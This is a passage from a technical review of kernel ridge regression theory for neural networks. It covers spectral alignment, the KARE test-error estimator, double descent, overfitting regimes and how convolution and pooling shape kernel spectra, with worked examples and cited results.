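| 5 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.0007 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.000002 | 0.52 |

The test error on the tail target is so high because the kernel fits the target partly with the top modes. With 20 examples, the prediction misses 0.98 of the target's power and adds about 0.72 of power in the top ten modes, where the target has none. Twenty values of a tail function always look a little like some combination of the top modes, and the kernel gives those modes much more weight.

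Simon and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens from the very first example. The error on mode i initially rises with n if

λᵢ < Σλⱼ²/[2(Σλⱼ + δ)].

In this example the threshold is about 0.45, so every tail mode is below it. The tail target's error is highest near n = 11, just after the examples outnumber the top modes. Such peaks are part of double descent, and label noise also produces them.

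The tail also affects how the kernel learns the top modes. When κ is much larger than 0.001, the tail's term in the equation is almost exactly 1/κ, the same as the contribution from a ridge of δ = 1. The thousand tiny eigenvalues therefore act on the top ten modes like an explicit penalty, even though the kernel fits every label.

Canatar and colleagues found the same pattern for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, such as the NTKs of fully connected networks. The modes are then polynomials, and modes of the same degree share an eigenvalue. In 25 dimensions there are 25 linear modes, 324 quadratic ones and 2,900 cubic ones. Kernel regression learns the modes in stages, one degree at a time, and each stage needs a number of examples comparable to the number of modes of that degree. During each stage, the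 higher-degree part of the target acts as extra label noise, and the higher-degree eigenvalues act as an extra ridge.

### Cumulative power

To measure how well a task suits a kernel, Canatar and colleagues list the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and compute the cumulative power distribution,

C(k) = (v₁² + … + vₖ²)/Σvᵢ².

C(k) is the share of the target's power in the first k modes. Task-model alignment is the concentration of power in the top modes. In the worked example, C(10) is 1 for the first target and 0 for the second. At n = 20, a target with C(10) = 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 1.70 ≈ 0.18, and about 94% of that error comes from the 10% of its power outside the first 10 modes.

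If two targets have the same kernel and input distribution, and one has a higher C(k) at every k, then that target has the lower normalised error (test error divided by the target's total power) at every n. This is because, without noise, the normalised error is an average of the terms E₀(1 − Lᵢ)², weighted by the shares of power vᵢ²/Σvⱼ². The terms depend only on the kernel, the ridge and n, and they are larger for smaller eigenvalues, which have lower learnability. Moving power towards larger eigenvalues therefore lowers the average. Label noise adds the same amount to both normalised errors if it is the same fraction of each target's power.

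If the two C(k) curves cross, the ranking can change with n. C(k) alone is not enough to rank two kernels on one target, because the kernels also differ in their eigenvalues.

### Tests on images and networks

In their first test on images, Canatar and colleagues used the NTK of a two-layer network on two MNIST tasks, telling zeros from ones and telling eights from nines. The predicted learning curves matched the measured ones, and the error fell faster for zeros and ones. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar on the two sets of images, but C(k) rose faster for zeros and ones, so the difference lay in how the labels were distributed over the modes. The theorem does not strictly apply to this comparison, because the two tasks use different images, and Canatar and colleagues call their explanation heuristic.

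They next ran kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. As before, the predicted and measured curves agreed, and the two datasets had similar eigenvalues but very different values of C(k). MNIST was better aligned and faster to learn. These curves show that the theory describes kernel regression on real images, but they are not evidence about neural networks, because a Gaussian kernel is not an NTK.

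Canatar and colleagues also tested the formula on a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, trained on a linear target in 25 dimensions. The network's test error followed the formula up to a certain n and then departed from it, which they attributed to the network's finite width. Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial targets and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both learnability and test error agreed well with their predictions, and in one experiment the agreement persisted down to a width of 20. The tasks were small, though, and Simon and colleagues suggest further tests with larger datasets and convolutional kernels.

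The formula also explains the deep bootstrap, in which the size of the training set hardly affects the test error after a fixed number of training steps, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. For kernels, stopping at time t has nearly the same effect as a ridge of δ = n/t. While training is short, ΣLᵢ is much smaller than n, so the equation for κ reduces to κ ≈ δ/n = 1/t, which does not depend on n. More data begins to help only when t exceeds 1/κ₀, where κ₀ is the value of κ that the same data would give without a ridge. Simon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with kernel regression on MNIST and found that the change occurs when the formula predicts. Their curves closely resemble those of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

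In their 2026 review, Lavie and colleagues still describe generalisation in the lazy regime as this problem of spectral alignment. The formula takes C(k) as given, so it doesn't explain why real tasks should have a high C(k) under the kernels of common networks.

### Kernel-target alignment

An older measure reduces the match between kernel and task to one number. Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor, Elisseeff and Kandola introduced kernel-target alignment in 2001. It treats the product of two inputs' labels as a kernel of its own and computes the cosine of the angle between that kernel and K. As Canatar and colleagues show, in terms of modes it is

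A = Σλᵢvᵢ² / (Σvᵢ² × √Σλᵢ²).

The alignment is between 0 and 1 and is easy to compute, but it can overstate or understate how well the kernel suits the target. Suppose a kernel has two modes, with eigenvalues 1 and 10⁻⁶, and 99% of the target's power is in the first. The alignment is 0.99, which looks nearly perfect, but the target's squared RKHS norm is 0.99/1 + 0.01/10⁻⁶, or about 10,000. Almost all of that norm comes from the remaining 1% of power, which is very hard to learn unless the ridge is very small. With a ridge of δ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, κ is about 10⁻⁵ and the second mode has a learnability of 0.09. The test error is then about 0.008, compared with 0.01 if the kernel had learned nothing of the second mode.

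The norm is also misleading, because the error is still small in absolute terms, yet the norm would keep the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound above 1 until n reached about 20,000. The alignment hides the difficult 1%, while that 1% dominates the norm. Using C(k) together with the eigenvalues avoids both problems.

Alignment can also be low for an easy task. In the worked example with 1,010 modes, the target in the top ten modes has an alignment of only 0.32, although 20 examples reduce its error to 0.012. The alignment is low because the kernel divides its weight equally among ten modes, and a single target can match only one direction among them. Alignment also does not depend on the ridge, so it cannot be used to choose one.

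### Estimating test error from the training data

Nobody using kernel regression in practice knows the eigenvalues and coefficients for the full distribution of data. Canatar and colleagues computed them from each whole dataset, including the test labels. This is legitimate for explaining a learning curve but useless for forecasting one. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, found a way around the problem. They derived a closely related theory with random-matrix methods, in which κ appears as the "signal capture threshold". In it, the ratio of training error to test error does not depend on the target:

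training error ≈ (δ/nκ)² × test error.

Everything needed to invert this relation is available from the training set. The training errors are the entries of δ(K + δI)⁻¹y, and κ is close to 1/Tr[(K + δI)⁻¹]. After substitution δ cancels from the front of the expression, leaving the kernel alignment risk estimator, or KARE:

KARE = n × yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (Tr[(K + δI)⁻¹])².

KARE is the same expression as generalised cross-validation, which statisticians have known since the late 1970s. It approximates leave-one-out testing, in which one removes a training example, fits the rest and checks the prediction for the removed example. For kernel regression, the leave-one-out error on example i is the i-th entry of (K + δI)⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (K + δI)⁻¹. KARE replaces those diagonal entries with their average.

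For example, for the previous section's two training inputs, which are 60° apart, K has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. Without a ridge, Tr(K⁻¹) = 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Equal labels of 1 give KARE = 2 × 4.5/4.5² ≈ 0.44, and opposite labels give 2 × 18/4.5² ≈ 1.78. Testing on the second input after training on the first alone gives the same values. With label 1 on the first input, the prediction at the second is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, so the squared error is (2/3)² ≈ 0.44 if the second label is 1 and (4/3)² ≈ 1.78 if it is −1. Training on both inputs gives zero training error in either case, but the KARE estimate is four times larger for opposite labels.

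Canatar and colleagues write that KARE no longer depends on the kernel or the task when the ridge goes to zero, but the example contradicts this. In *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) object to Jacot and colleagues' work, arguing that training error barely predicts test error because a kernel can fit almost any labels. This is true of raw training error, but the objection mostly doesn't apply to KARE, which divides out the factor that makes training error small.

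Jacot and colleagues tested KARE on 2,000 MNIST training images of sevens and nines, and on 1,000 examples from Higgs, a particle-physics dataset. KARE closely tracked the measured test error across many values of the ridge and length scale, for Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and for a third kernel based on the sum of absolute differences. With only 200 MNIST images, both KARE and fourfold cross-validation identified the best settings, but cross-validation has to refit the model several times for each candidate setting.

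Their proof guarantees accuracy only if the ridge δ is large compared with √n times the sum of the eigenvalues, so it does not cover small ridges. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) reports that on low-dimensional data KARE does in fact fail for small ridges, though it works for large ones.

### KARE as a training objective

KARE estimates test error and is differentiable, so one can minimise it directly. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, did this with the empirical NTK of a finite network. They adjusted the network's parameters by gradient descent to lower the kernel's KARE, ignoring the network's own output, and then made predictions by kernel regression with the final kernel. They compared this method with an ordinarily trained network and with that network's after-kernel, which is its empirical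 NTK at the end of training.

The KARE-trained kernel had the lowest error on an artificial target that varies along one direction in ten dimensions, with 1,000 examples, followed by the after-kernel and then the network. The KARE-trained kernel also did best on Higgs and, by a smaller margin, on MNIST. The table gives average accuracy on 121 small classification datasets from the UCI repository.

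| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| NTK trained with KARE | 85.45% |
| Recursive feature machine, a kernel method that learns features | 85.37% |
| After-kernel | 85.13% |
| Fixed Laplacian kernel | 83.76% |
| Fixed NTK | 82.70% |
| Trained network | 79.37% |

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. For the NTK methods, Schwab and colleagues report the highest out-of-sample accuracy over a grid of settings, so the test data helped to choose the settings. The first three rows are too close to rank when accuracy is measured this way. The gap to the plain network is larger, but most of it also appears with the after-kernel, so training on KARE contributes little to it. The theoretical argument for KARE also assumes a kernel chosen without looking at the labels, but here gradient descent tunes thousands of kernel parameters on the same labels that enter the estimate.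 Schwab and colleagues leave guarantees for this case to future work.

### Assumptions and proofs

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan first calculated the test error with the replica method, as *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) notes. Physicists developed this method for materials with impurities frozen at random positions, and here the random training set replaces the impurities. The calculation needs the average of ln Z, where Z sums over all possible predictors. That average is hard to compute, but the average of Zˢ for a whole number s is easier, because it describes s copies of the system that share one training set. One computes it for whole s, extends the result to s = 0, and recovers the average of ln Z from the limit of (Zˢ − 1)/s. The extension to s = 0 is not rigorous, and neither is the additional assumption that the copies are interchangeable.

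Simon and colleagues do not use replicas, but they keep the other main assumption, that replacing the values of the modes on a random input with independent normal variables does not change the test error. Jacot and colleagues make a version of the same assumption. It is not literally true, because the modes can depend on each other: if a, b and ab are all modes, the values of a and b determine the value of ab. The hope is that such dependence averages out when there are many modes and examples.

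*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) shows that replacing real kernel features with independent Gaussian ones gives the same error asymptotically if the ridge is strong. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) is about a failure of this replacement in random-feature models, which use a finite set of random features instead of a full kernel.

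Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, gave the most general of these proofs. Earlier ones required features that behave much like independent variables, or very smooth targets. Misiakiewicz and Saeed divide the modes into a top group and a tail. The top modes must rarely take extreme values, and the tail must add almost the same amount to every diagonal entry of K and almost nothing to the other entries, as a ridge would. The formula then holds with high probability for a single training set, up to an explicit relative error, even if the target's RKHS norm is infinite. Under the same conditions, they prove that generalised cross-validation, and hence KARE, tracks the test error down to a ridge of zero.

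They verify the conditions for rotation-invariant kernels on a d-dimensional sphere, where the relative error shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 24, d^(−1/4) is about 0.45, which is a weak guarantee, but in their 24-dimensional simulations the predicted and measured curves nearly coincide for n from 2 to 20,000. No theorem can cover every kernel, because it is easy to construct kernels whose test error keeps varying between training sets however large n is.

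The formula's conditions are hard to check for real images. Misiakiewicz and Saeed instead estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 MNIST images and compared the formula with interpolation by a five-layer ReLU NTK and two Gaussian kernels. The predictions matched the measured errors for training sets ranging from a few images to 20,000.

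## Fitting noisy labels without ruining the prediction, 2019–2023

Label noise contributes E₀σ² to the formula for test error. Subtracting σ², the noise in the test labels, leaves (E₀ − 1)σ², the excess error from fitting noise in the training labels. Without a ridge, this excess error can range from almost zero to infinity, depending on n and the kernel's eigenvalues.

### Double descent

In 2019, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak when the model is barely large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again. A similar peak appears when the model is fixed and the number of training examples, n, grows. Canatar and colleagues explain this peak using a kernel with N modes of equal eigenvalue and a target of total power 1.

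Let α = n/N. Without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to n as long as α is below 1, so each is α and E₀ = 1/(1 − α). Once there are more examples than modes, every learnability is 1 and E₀ = α/(α − 1). The error against the noise-free target is therefore

1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) if α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) if α > 1.

| α | No noise, no ridge | σ² = 0.1, no ridge | σ² = 0.1, ridge δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
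| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The peak comes entirely from variance, the part of the error due to differences between training sets. The average prediction recovers a share α of the target below α = 1 and all of it from α = 1 onwards, so its squared error falls as (1 − α)² to zero and stays there. Below α = 1, the variance is α(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α), and only the noise term, σ²α/(1 − α), grows without limit as α approaches 1.

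When n is close to N, some combination of the modes is almost zero on every training input but not on new inputs. Fitting noise with that combination takes a very large coefficient, which causes large errors on new inputs. The smallest-norm solution avoids such coefficients when there are many more modes than examples, and the noise averages out when there are many more examples than modes.

A ridge removes the peak by penalising large coefficients. If each eigenvalue is 1/N, the best ridge is δ = σ² for every n, and the error then falls steadily as n grows (last column of the table). Canatar and colleagues also added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and a small ridge. The test error peaked on both datasets, and again only the variance caused the peak.

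Simon and colleagues describe the peak as overconfidence. E₀ becomes infinite when all n units of learnability go to the top n modes, which happens if the eigenvalues drop sharply near the n-th. E₀ is lower when some of the learnability is spread over further modes or absorbed by a ridge.

### Weak modes as a ridge

In the previous section's worked example, the weak modes acted on the strong ones like a ridge. How much they reduce the harm from noise depends on their number. Suppose there are again 10 modes of eigenvalue 1, with a tail of M weak modes whose eigenvalues add up to 1, and we train on 200 examples without a ridge.

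| | M = 1,000 | M = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ridge κ | 0.0043 | 0.0053 |
| Learnability of each top mode | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learnability of each tail mode | 0.19 | 0.0019 |
| Excess error due to noise | 0.30σ² | 0.054σ² |

Both kernels fit every noisy label. Ordinary regression on the top ten modes alone does not, and its excess error is (10/190)σ², or about 0.053σ². With the wider tail, interpolation therefore adds almost no error beyond that of the regression.

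The tail contributes about 1 to the kernel between an input and itself. Between two different inputs it contributes a random number of typical size 1/√M, which is 0.03 for the shorter tail and 0.003 for the longer one. As M grows, the tail's contribution to K(X,X) approaches the identity matrix, which is what a ridge of δ = 1 adds. The prediction is then a smooth function, close to the one the top modes would give with that ridge, plus narrow spikes that reach the noisy labels at the training inputs. A new input almost never falls on a spike. Theorists call such effects implicit regularisation, because they penalise complexity without an added penalty.

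The same mechanism explains why learning curves can have several peaks. For rotation-invariant kernels on a high-dimensional sphere, Canatar and colleagues show that the equal-mode formula applies to each polynomial degree in turn, with

effective ridge = (δ + total eigenvalue weight of higher degrees) / (eigenvalue weight of this degree),

effective noise = (σ² + target power in higher degrees) / (target power in this degree).

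Each degree can add at most one peak, and whether it does depends on the effective ridge r and the effective noise. For example, if r is 1 or more, the error rises at some point only if the effective noise exceeds 2r + 1. Slowly decaying eigenvalues suppress the peaks by making the effective ridge large. The NTKs of deep ReLU networks have flatter spectra than those of shallow ones, so they get more of this regularisation at low degrees.

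### More random features

Double descent usually refers to the effect of varying a model's size, but an infinite-width kernel has no size to vary. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) therefore studied random-feature regression in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. This method covers networks with one hidden layer in which the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights are trained. As the number of features m grows, random-feature regression approaches ordinary kernel regression.

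Without a ridge, their formula for m > n reduces to

test error = error of the infinite-width kernel + n/(m − n) × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ² + σ²].

For m < n, the test error is n/(n − m) times the same bracket, with learnabilities that add up to m instead of n. Both expressions become infinite at m = n. The table applies them to the worked example from the previous section, a kernel with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 of eigenvalue 0.001. The example has 20 training examples, a target in the top modes and no label noise.

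| Features m | Test error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 1.82 |
| 21 | 1.69 |
| 40 | 0.096 |
| 220 | 0.021 |
| infinite | 0.012 |

The peak appears even without label noise, because the unlearned part of the target acts as noise. Past the peak, more features always help.

A well-chosen ridge removes the peak here too. *More is Better* proves that if the ridge is tuned for each model, adding features or examples never increases the error, and strictly reduces it if the target has any power in modes with non-zero eigenvalues. As n grows, the ridge can be raised just enough to keep every learnability the same, so the only other change in the error formula is a smaller prefactor. A similar argument works for m. Infinite overparameterisation is therefore optimal for this kind of model. Random features approximate the infinite-width kernel with some sampling error, which shrinks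 as more features are added.

The theorem is about the formula, whose derivation assumes Gaussian features. The formula still closely matched experiments with 256 CIFAR-10 images and random ReLU features. The theorem holds for every target, including targets for which the infinite-width kernel is a poor choice, so it explains why a larger model does no worse but not why the final error is low. It does not cover networks that train their hidden layers. Some of these networks get worse as they widen, as the lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues did.

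### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler introduced the term benign overfitting in 2020 for interpolation whose excess error vanishes as n grows and the noise level stays fixed. They studied linear regression with infinitely many features, which is mathematically the same as kernel regression, and found that benign overfitting happens only if the eigenvalues decay at a particular, very slow rate.

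In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues added two categories. Overfitting is tempered if the test error approaches a finite value above the best possible one, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, approaches that of random guessing. They took the limit of the test-error formula without a ridge for three kinds of spectrum.

| Eigenvalues | Limit of test error, test noise included | Type | Kernels |
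|---|---|---|---|
| i⁻¹(ln i)^(−a), with a > 1 | σ² | benign | no well-known kernel in finite dimension |
| i^(−a), with a > 1 | aσ² | tempered | Laplacian, ReLU NTKs |
| i^(−ln i), or faster decay | infinite | catastrophic | Gaussian |

For eigenvalues λᵢ = i^(−a), the tempered limit E₀ = a follows from differentiating the sum of the learnabilities, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with respect to ln κ. The sum equals n and is proportional to κ^(−1/a), so its derivative is −n/a. Differentiating term by term shows that it is also −ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). Equating the two gives ΣLᵢ² = n(1 − 1/a), so E₀ = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) = a. E₀ grows with a because faster eigenvalue decay leaves fewer weak modes to act as a ridge.

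For data on a d-dimensional surface, the Laplacian kernel has a = 1 + 1/d, and so do the NTKs of fully connected ReLU networks for inputs on a sphere. The excess error is then σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. Other activation functions can give different results, because almost any rotation-invariant kernel on the sphere, including the Gaussian, is the NTK of some wide network. With a fixed positive ridge, all three spectra are benign, but the prediction no longer fits every label.

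Mallinar and colleagues checked these predictions by training on pure noise labels. With no ridge, the Laplacian kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's eventually diverged. With a ridge of 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's error approached the best possible value. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel needed more examples before its error began to diverge, so a catastrophic kernel can look harmless at realistic sample sizes. For artificial kernels with exact power-law spectra, the error at n = 1,024 was close to aσ².

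### Noisy labels in trained networks

Mallinar and colleagues then ran similar tests on ordinary networks. They trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped a varying share of the training labels, and measured the error on clean test labels. Flipping more labels raised the test error. As the training sets grew, the curves of test error against the share of flipped labels settled on a limit well above zero. Across their classification tasks, the limiting curves were roughly straight lines of slope one, so flipping another 10% of the labels added about 10 percentage points of error. Even on an artificial task where the correct label was always the same, a three-layer network that fitted slightly noisy labels did not learn the constant answer.

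Trained networks thus appear to be tempered, like their ReLU NTKs. The match is only qualitative, because the kernel theory predicts squared error and does not explain the slope of one. The datasets were also of moderate size.

When training stopped early, by contrast, the test error of ResNets approached zero as n grew, despite considerable label noise. This experiment used images of the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In a regression task whose labels were a constant plus noise, a network's test error came close to the best possible early in training, rose as the network began to fit the noise, then levelled off. Kernel theory predicts this pattern too, since stopping early has nearly the same effect as a ridge.

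### When fitting every label is best

Practitioners often fit their training data with nearly zero error, which may seem odd if interpolating noisy labels always makes predictions worse. Simon, Karkada and colleagues argue that the limit of fixed noise and infinite n is misleading. The unlearned part of the target shrinks as n grows, so only noise remains in that limit, and it is best to fit as little of it as possible. In real experiments n is finite, and the unlearned part of the target may be much larger than the noise.

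They consider tasks with eigenvalues λᵢ = i^(−a) and target power vᵢ² = i^(−b). Let ρ be the noise variance divided by the test error that interpolation would have without noise. For large n, a ridge of essentially zero is optimal exactly when

ρ ≤ (b − a) / (a(a − 1)).

The target's power must therefore decay at least as fast as the eigenvalues, and the noise must not be too large. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.5, for instance, the threshold is 1.25, so interpolation is still best when the noise variance slightly exceeds the noise-free error. If b is a little below a, the best ridge is small but not zero. With a = 1.3, b = 1.2 and no noise, the training error at the best ridge is about 8% of the test error.

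The condition can fail as the dataset grows. The noise-free error falls as n to the power −(b − 1). With a = 1.2, b = 1.5 and fixed noise, ρ therefore grows like √n. If ρ is 0.1 at 10,000 examples, it reaches the threshold at about 1.6 million, and beyond that size a positive ridge is better.

*More is Better* tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with the NTK of a convolutional network. On all four datasets, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. Adding label noise moved the optimum to a positive ridge, as predicted. The two exponents also predicted how test error varied with the amount of fitting. Only the shape of these curves counts as evidence, because the paper fitted their overall heights and estimated b from the kernel's own test errors. The predicted and measured shapes agreed well, with no sign of appreciable noise in the original labels.

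### Is kernel regression the wrong model?

Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, proved that when the dimension is fixed, a broad class of kernels depending only on the difference between two inputs cannot overfit benignly. Rakhlin and Zhai had already shown this for the Laplacian kernel in 2019, even with a length scale adapted to the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, conclude from such results that kernel regression may not be the right way to explain benign overfitting, which they describe as widely observed in neural networks.

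The objection is weakened by the fact that the networks in question mostly do not overfit benignly in the technical sense. Zhang and colleagues' networks predicted well after fitting the true labels of CIFAR-10, but those labels contain little noise, and kernels can also predict well after fitting such labels. When Mallinar and colleagues added noise, the fully trained networks showed tempered overfitting.

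The theorems also leave room for good predictions. They rule out an excess error that vanishes, not one that is small, and for the ReLU NTK it is only σ²/d. If the dimension grows along with n, it can even vanish. Li and colleagues review a bound by Liang and co-authors for interpolation with n proportional to d^γ. Apart from constants, it is

d^(l − γ) + d^(γ − l − 1), where l is γ rounded down.

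With γ = 1.5, both terms are d^(−1/2), which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and about 1,000 examples. The first term is roughly the number of modes already learned divided by n, and the second is n divided by the number of weak modes. These are the same two sources of error as in the example with 10 strong modes and a long tail. When γ is a whole number, the bound does not shrink, which is another form of multiple descent. It is debatable which limit suits real data. Mallinar and colleagues prefer a fixed dimension, since collecting more images does not add pixels.

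Kernels can also overfit benignly in fixed dimension. *Mind the spikes* (2023) achieves this by adding a narrow spike to a smooth kernel, which deliberately reproduces the effect of a long tail of weak modes. Standard kernels lack such spikes, so the objection would be strong again if ordinary networks turned out to fit noisy labels benignly in fixed dimension. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) studies that possibility, but with specially chosen initial weights.

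## Why natural tasks align with the kernel, 2019–2026

Explaining generalisation by alignment may be circular. Kernel regression generalises well when C(k), the share of the target's power in the top k modes, rises quickly with k. But Canatar and colleagues calculated C(k) from the labels, including the test labels. If a task counts as suitable because its labels lie along the modes that the kernel learns first, calling it suitable may only mean that the kernel can learn it.

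The charge goes too far in one respect, because a single set of coefficients fixes the predicted error at every sample size n and every ridge, and those predictions could have been wrong. But the predictions do not explain why the labels for pictures of digits and animals align with the kernel's top modes, when almost all possible labellings align no better than random ones. An explanation would have to derive the top modes from the architecture and the inputs, without using the labels, and then give a reason why the labels that interest people lie along those modes.

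### Polynomials on a sphere

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the modes of a rotation-invariant kernel, such as a fully connected network's NTK, are the spherical harmonics, polynomials that generalise the sines and cosines on a circle. All modes of the same degree share one eigenvalue. For large d, there are about d^k/k! modes of degree k. For 784-pixel images, this gives 784 linear modes, about 308,000 quadratic ones and about 81 million cubic ones.

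Canatar and colleagues showed that learning the degree-k part of a target takes about as many examples as there are modes of that degree, which is on the order of d^k. Li and colleagues describe a theorem by Ghorbani and co-authors that makes this precise when the input dimension d is large. If the number of examples n is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1), kernel regression with a small ridge recovers the part of the target of degree k or less and misses the rest. No other weighted sum of the functions K(xᵢ, ·) does better.

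When d is fixed, the key quantity is how fast the eigenvalues fall with the degree k. According to *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020), they fall as k^(−d) for the NTKs of fully connected ReLU networks. The number of modes up to degree k grows as k^(d−1), so the i-th largest eigenvalue falls as i^(−d/(d−1)), a slow power law that makes overfitting tempered for these kernels. The modes with the largest eigenvalues are the smoothest functions. A function with a finite RKHS norm must have coefficients that shrink quickly with degree, which amounts to having about d/2 bounded derivatives.

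This suggests that natural tasks align with the kernel because their labels vary smoothly, as a small change to an image rarely changes what it shows. In high dimensions, however, smoothness alone guarantees very little. For functions with r derivatives in d dimensions, Li and colleagues show that the best guaranteed error with n training examples scales as n to the power −2r/(2r + d). With r = 1 and d = 784, the exponent is about −0.0025, so halving the error would take about 10¹¹⁸ times as much data. Kernel error on real images falls far faster than that, so the images or their labels must have more structure than smoothness.

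### Deep and shallow kernels

Depth might seem to supply that structure, but Bietti and Bach proved that in fully connected ReLU kernels it hardly changes the spectrum. The decay of the eigenvalues depends on how the kernel behaves when two inputs are almost identical or almost opposite. Write x·x′ = 1 − t for two inputs of length one. If the kernel near t = 0 is a polynomial in t plus a term proportional to t^ν, where ν is not a whole number, and behaves similarly near opposite inputs, the eigenvalues generally fall as k^(−d − 2ν + 1). The NTK of a network with one hidden layer is approximately

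K = 1 − √(2t)/2π

for small t, so ν = 1/2 and the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d). The square root is the angle between the inputs. It appears because a ReLU unit can be active on one input and inactive on the other, with a probability proportional to that angle.

Each further layer applies the same functions to the similarities from the layer below. This makes the square-root term larger but leaves its power at 1/2, so only the constant in front of k^(−d) changes. Two kernels whose eigenvalues differ only by constant factors contain the same functions, and their norms agree up to a constant. The Laplacian kernel, which has no layers, also has a square-root term, so it contains the same functions as the NTK of a deep fully connected network. Without bias terms, the NTK with one hidden layer lacks the modes of high odd degree, but a small modification restores them.

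Bietti and Bach compared these kernels by training each on 50,000 images.

| Kernel | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NTK, 2 layers | 98.49% | 90.65% |
| NTK, 3 layers | 98.53% | 90.62% |
| NTK, 4 layers | 98.49% | 90.55% |
| NTK, 5 layers | 98.46% | 90.50% |
| Laplacian | 98.39% | 90.38% |

They conclude that kernels do not adequately explain what fully connected networks gain from depth. The theorem is stronger evidence for this than the table, because depth also does little for ordinary networks on MNIST. The decay exponent also leaves out constants that can matter a great deal. Hayou and colleagues' 300-layer kernel performed at chance, although its eigenvalues follow the same power law.

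### Locality and pooling

The kernel of a fully connected network cannot use the layout of an image. It depends only on the inner products between inputs, which stay the same if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, so their kernels depend on the layout.

In *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021) calculated the effect for simplified images. Each image is a ring of d pixels, each randomly +1 or −1, and a patch is q neighbouring pixels. The NTK of a network with one convolutional layer compares the patches at matching positions in two images and averages the results.

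The modes are products of pixels, such as x₁x₂x₅, which has degree 3. A fully connected kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all products of the same degree. The convolutional kernel gives each product an eigenvalue proportional to the number of patches that contain all its pixels. Products of close neighbours therefore have the largest eigenvalues of their degree. Products that don't fit into any patch have an eigenvalue of zero, which reduces the space of learnable functions from 2^d dimensions to d·2^(q−1) + 1.

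Many networks follow convolution with pooling, which averages the responses over ω neighbouring positions. The modes are then weighted sums of shifted copies of the same product. Pooling raises the eigenvalue if the weights vary slowly with position and lowers it if they vary quickly. With global pooling, where ω = d, only sums with equal weights keep a non-zero eigenvalue, so the kernel can learn only functions that are unaffected by shifting the image around the ring.

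The table gives the number of examples needed, up to constant factors, to learn a polynomial of degree k that is local and unaffected by shifts.

| Kernel | Examples needed | For k = 3, d = 30, q = 10, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^k | 27,000 |
| Convolution | d·q^(k−1) | 3,000 |
| Full-size patches, global pooling | d^(k−1) | 900 |
| Convolution, local pooling | d·q^(k−1)/ω | 600 |
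| Convolution, global pooling | q^(k−1) | 100 |

Misiakiewicz and Mei tested the five kernels with the settings in the last column. The target was the sum of all products of three adjacent pixels, and the kernels learned it in the predicted order. Convolution and pooling reduce the number of examples needed by a larger factor as images grow. For 784 pixels and patches of 25, the number needed for a cubic target falls from about 480 million to 490,000 with convolution, and to 625 when global pooling is added.

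They then changed the target by giving alternate products opposite signs. The convolutional kernel without pooling learned this target as easily as the first. Local pooling made the target harder to learn, and the kernels with global pooling never did better than predicting zero. So pooling helps only if the task has the matching symmetry.

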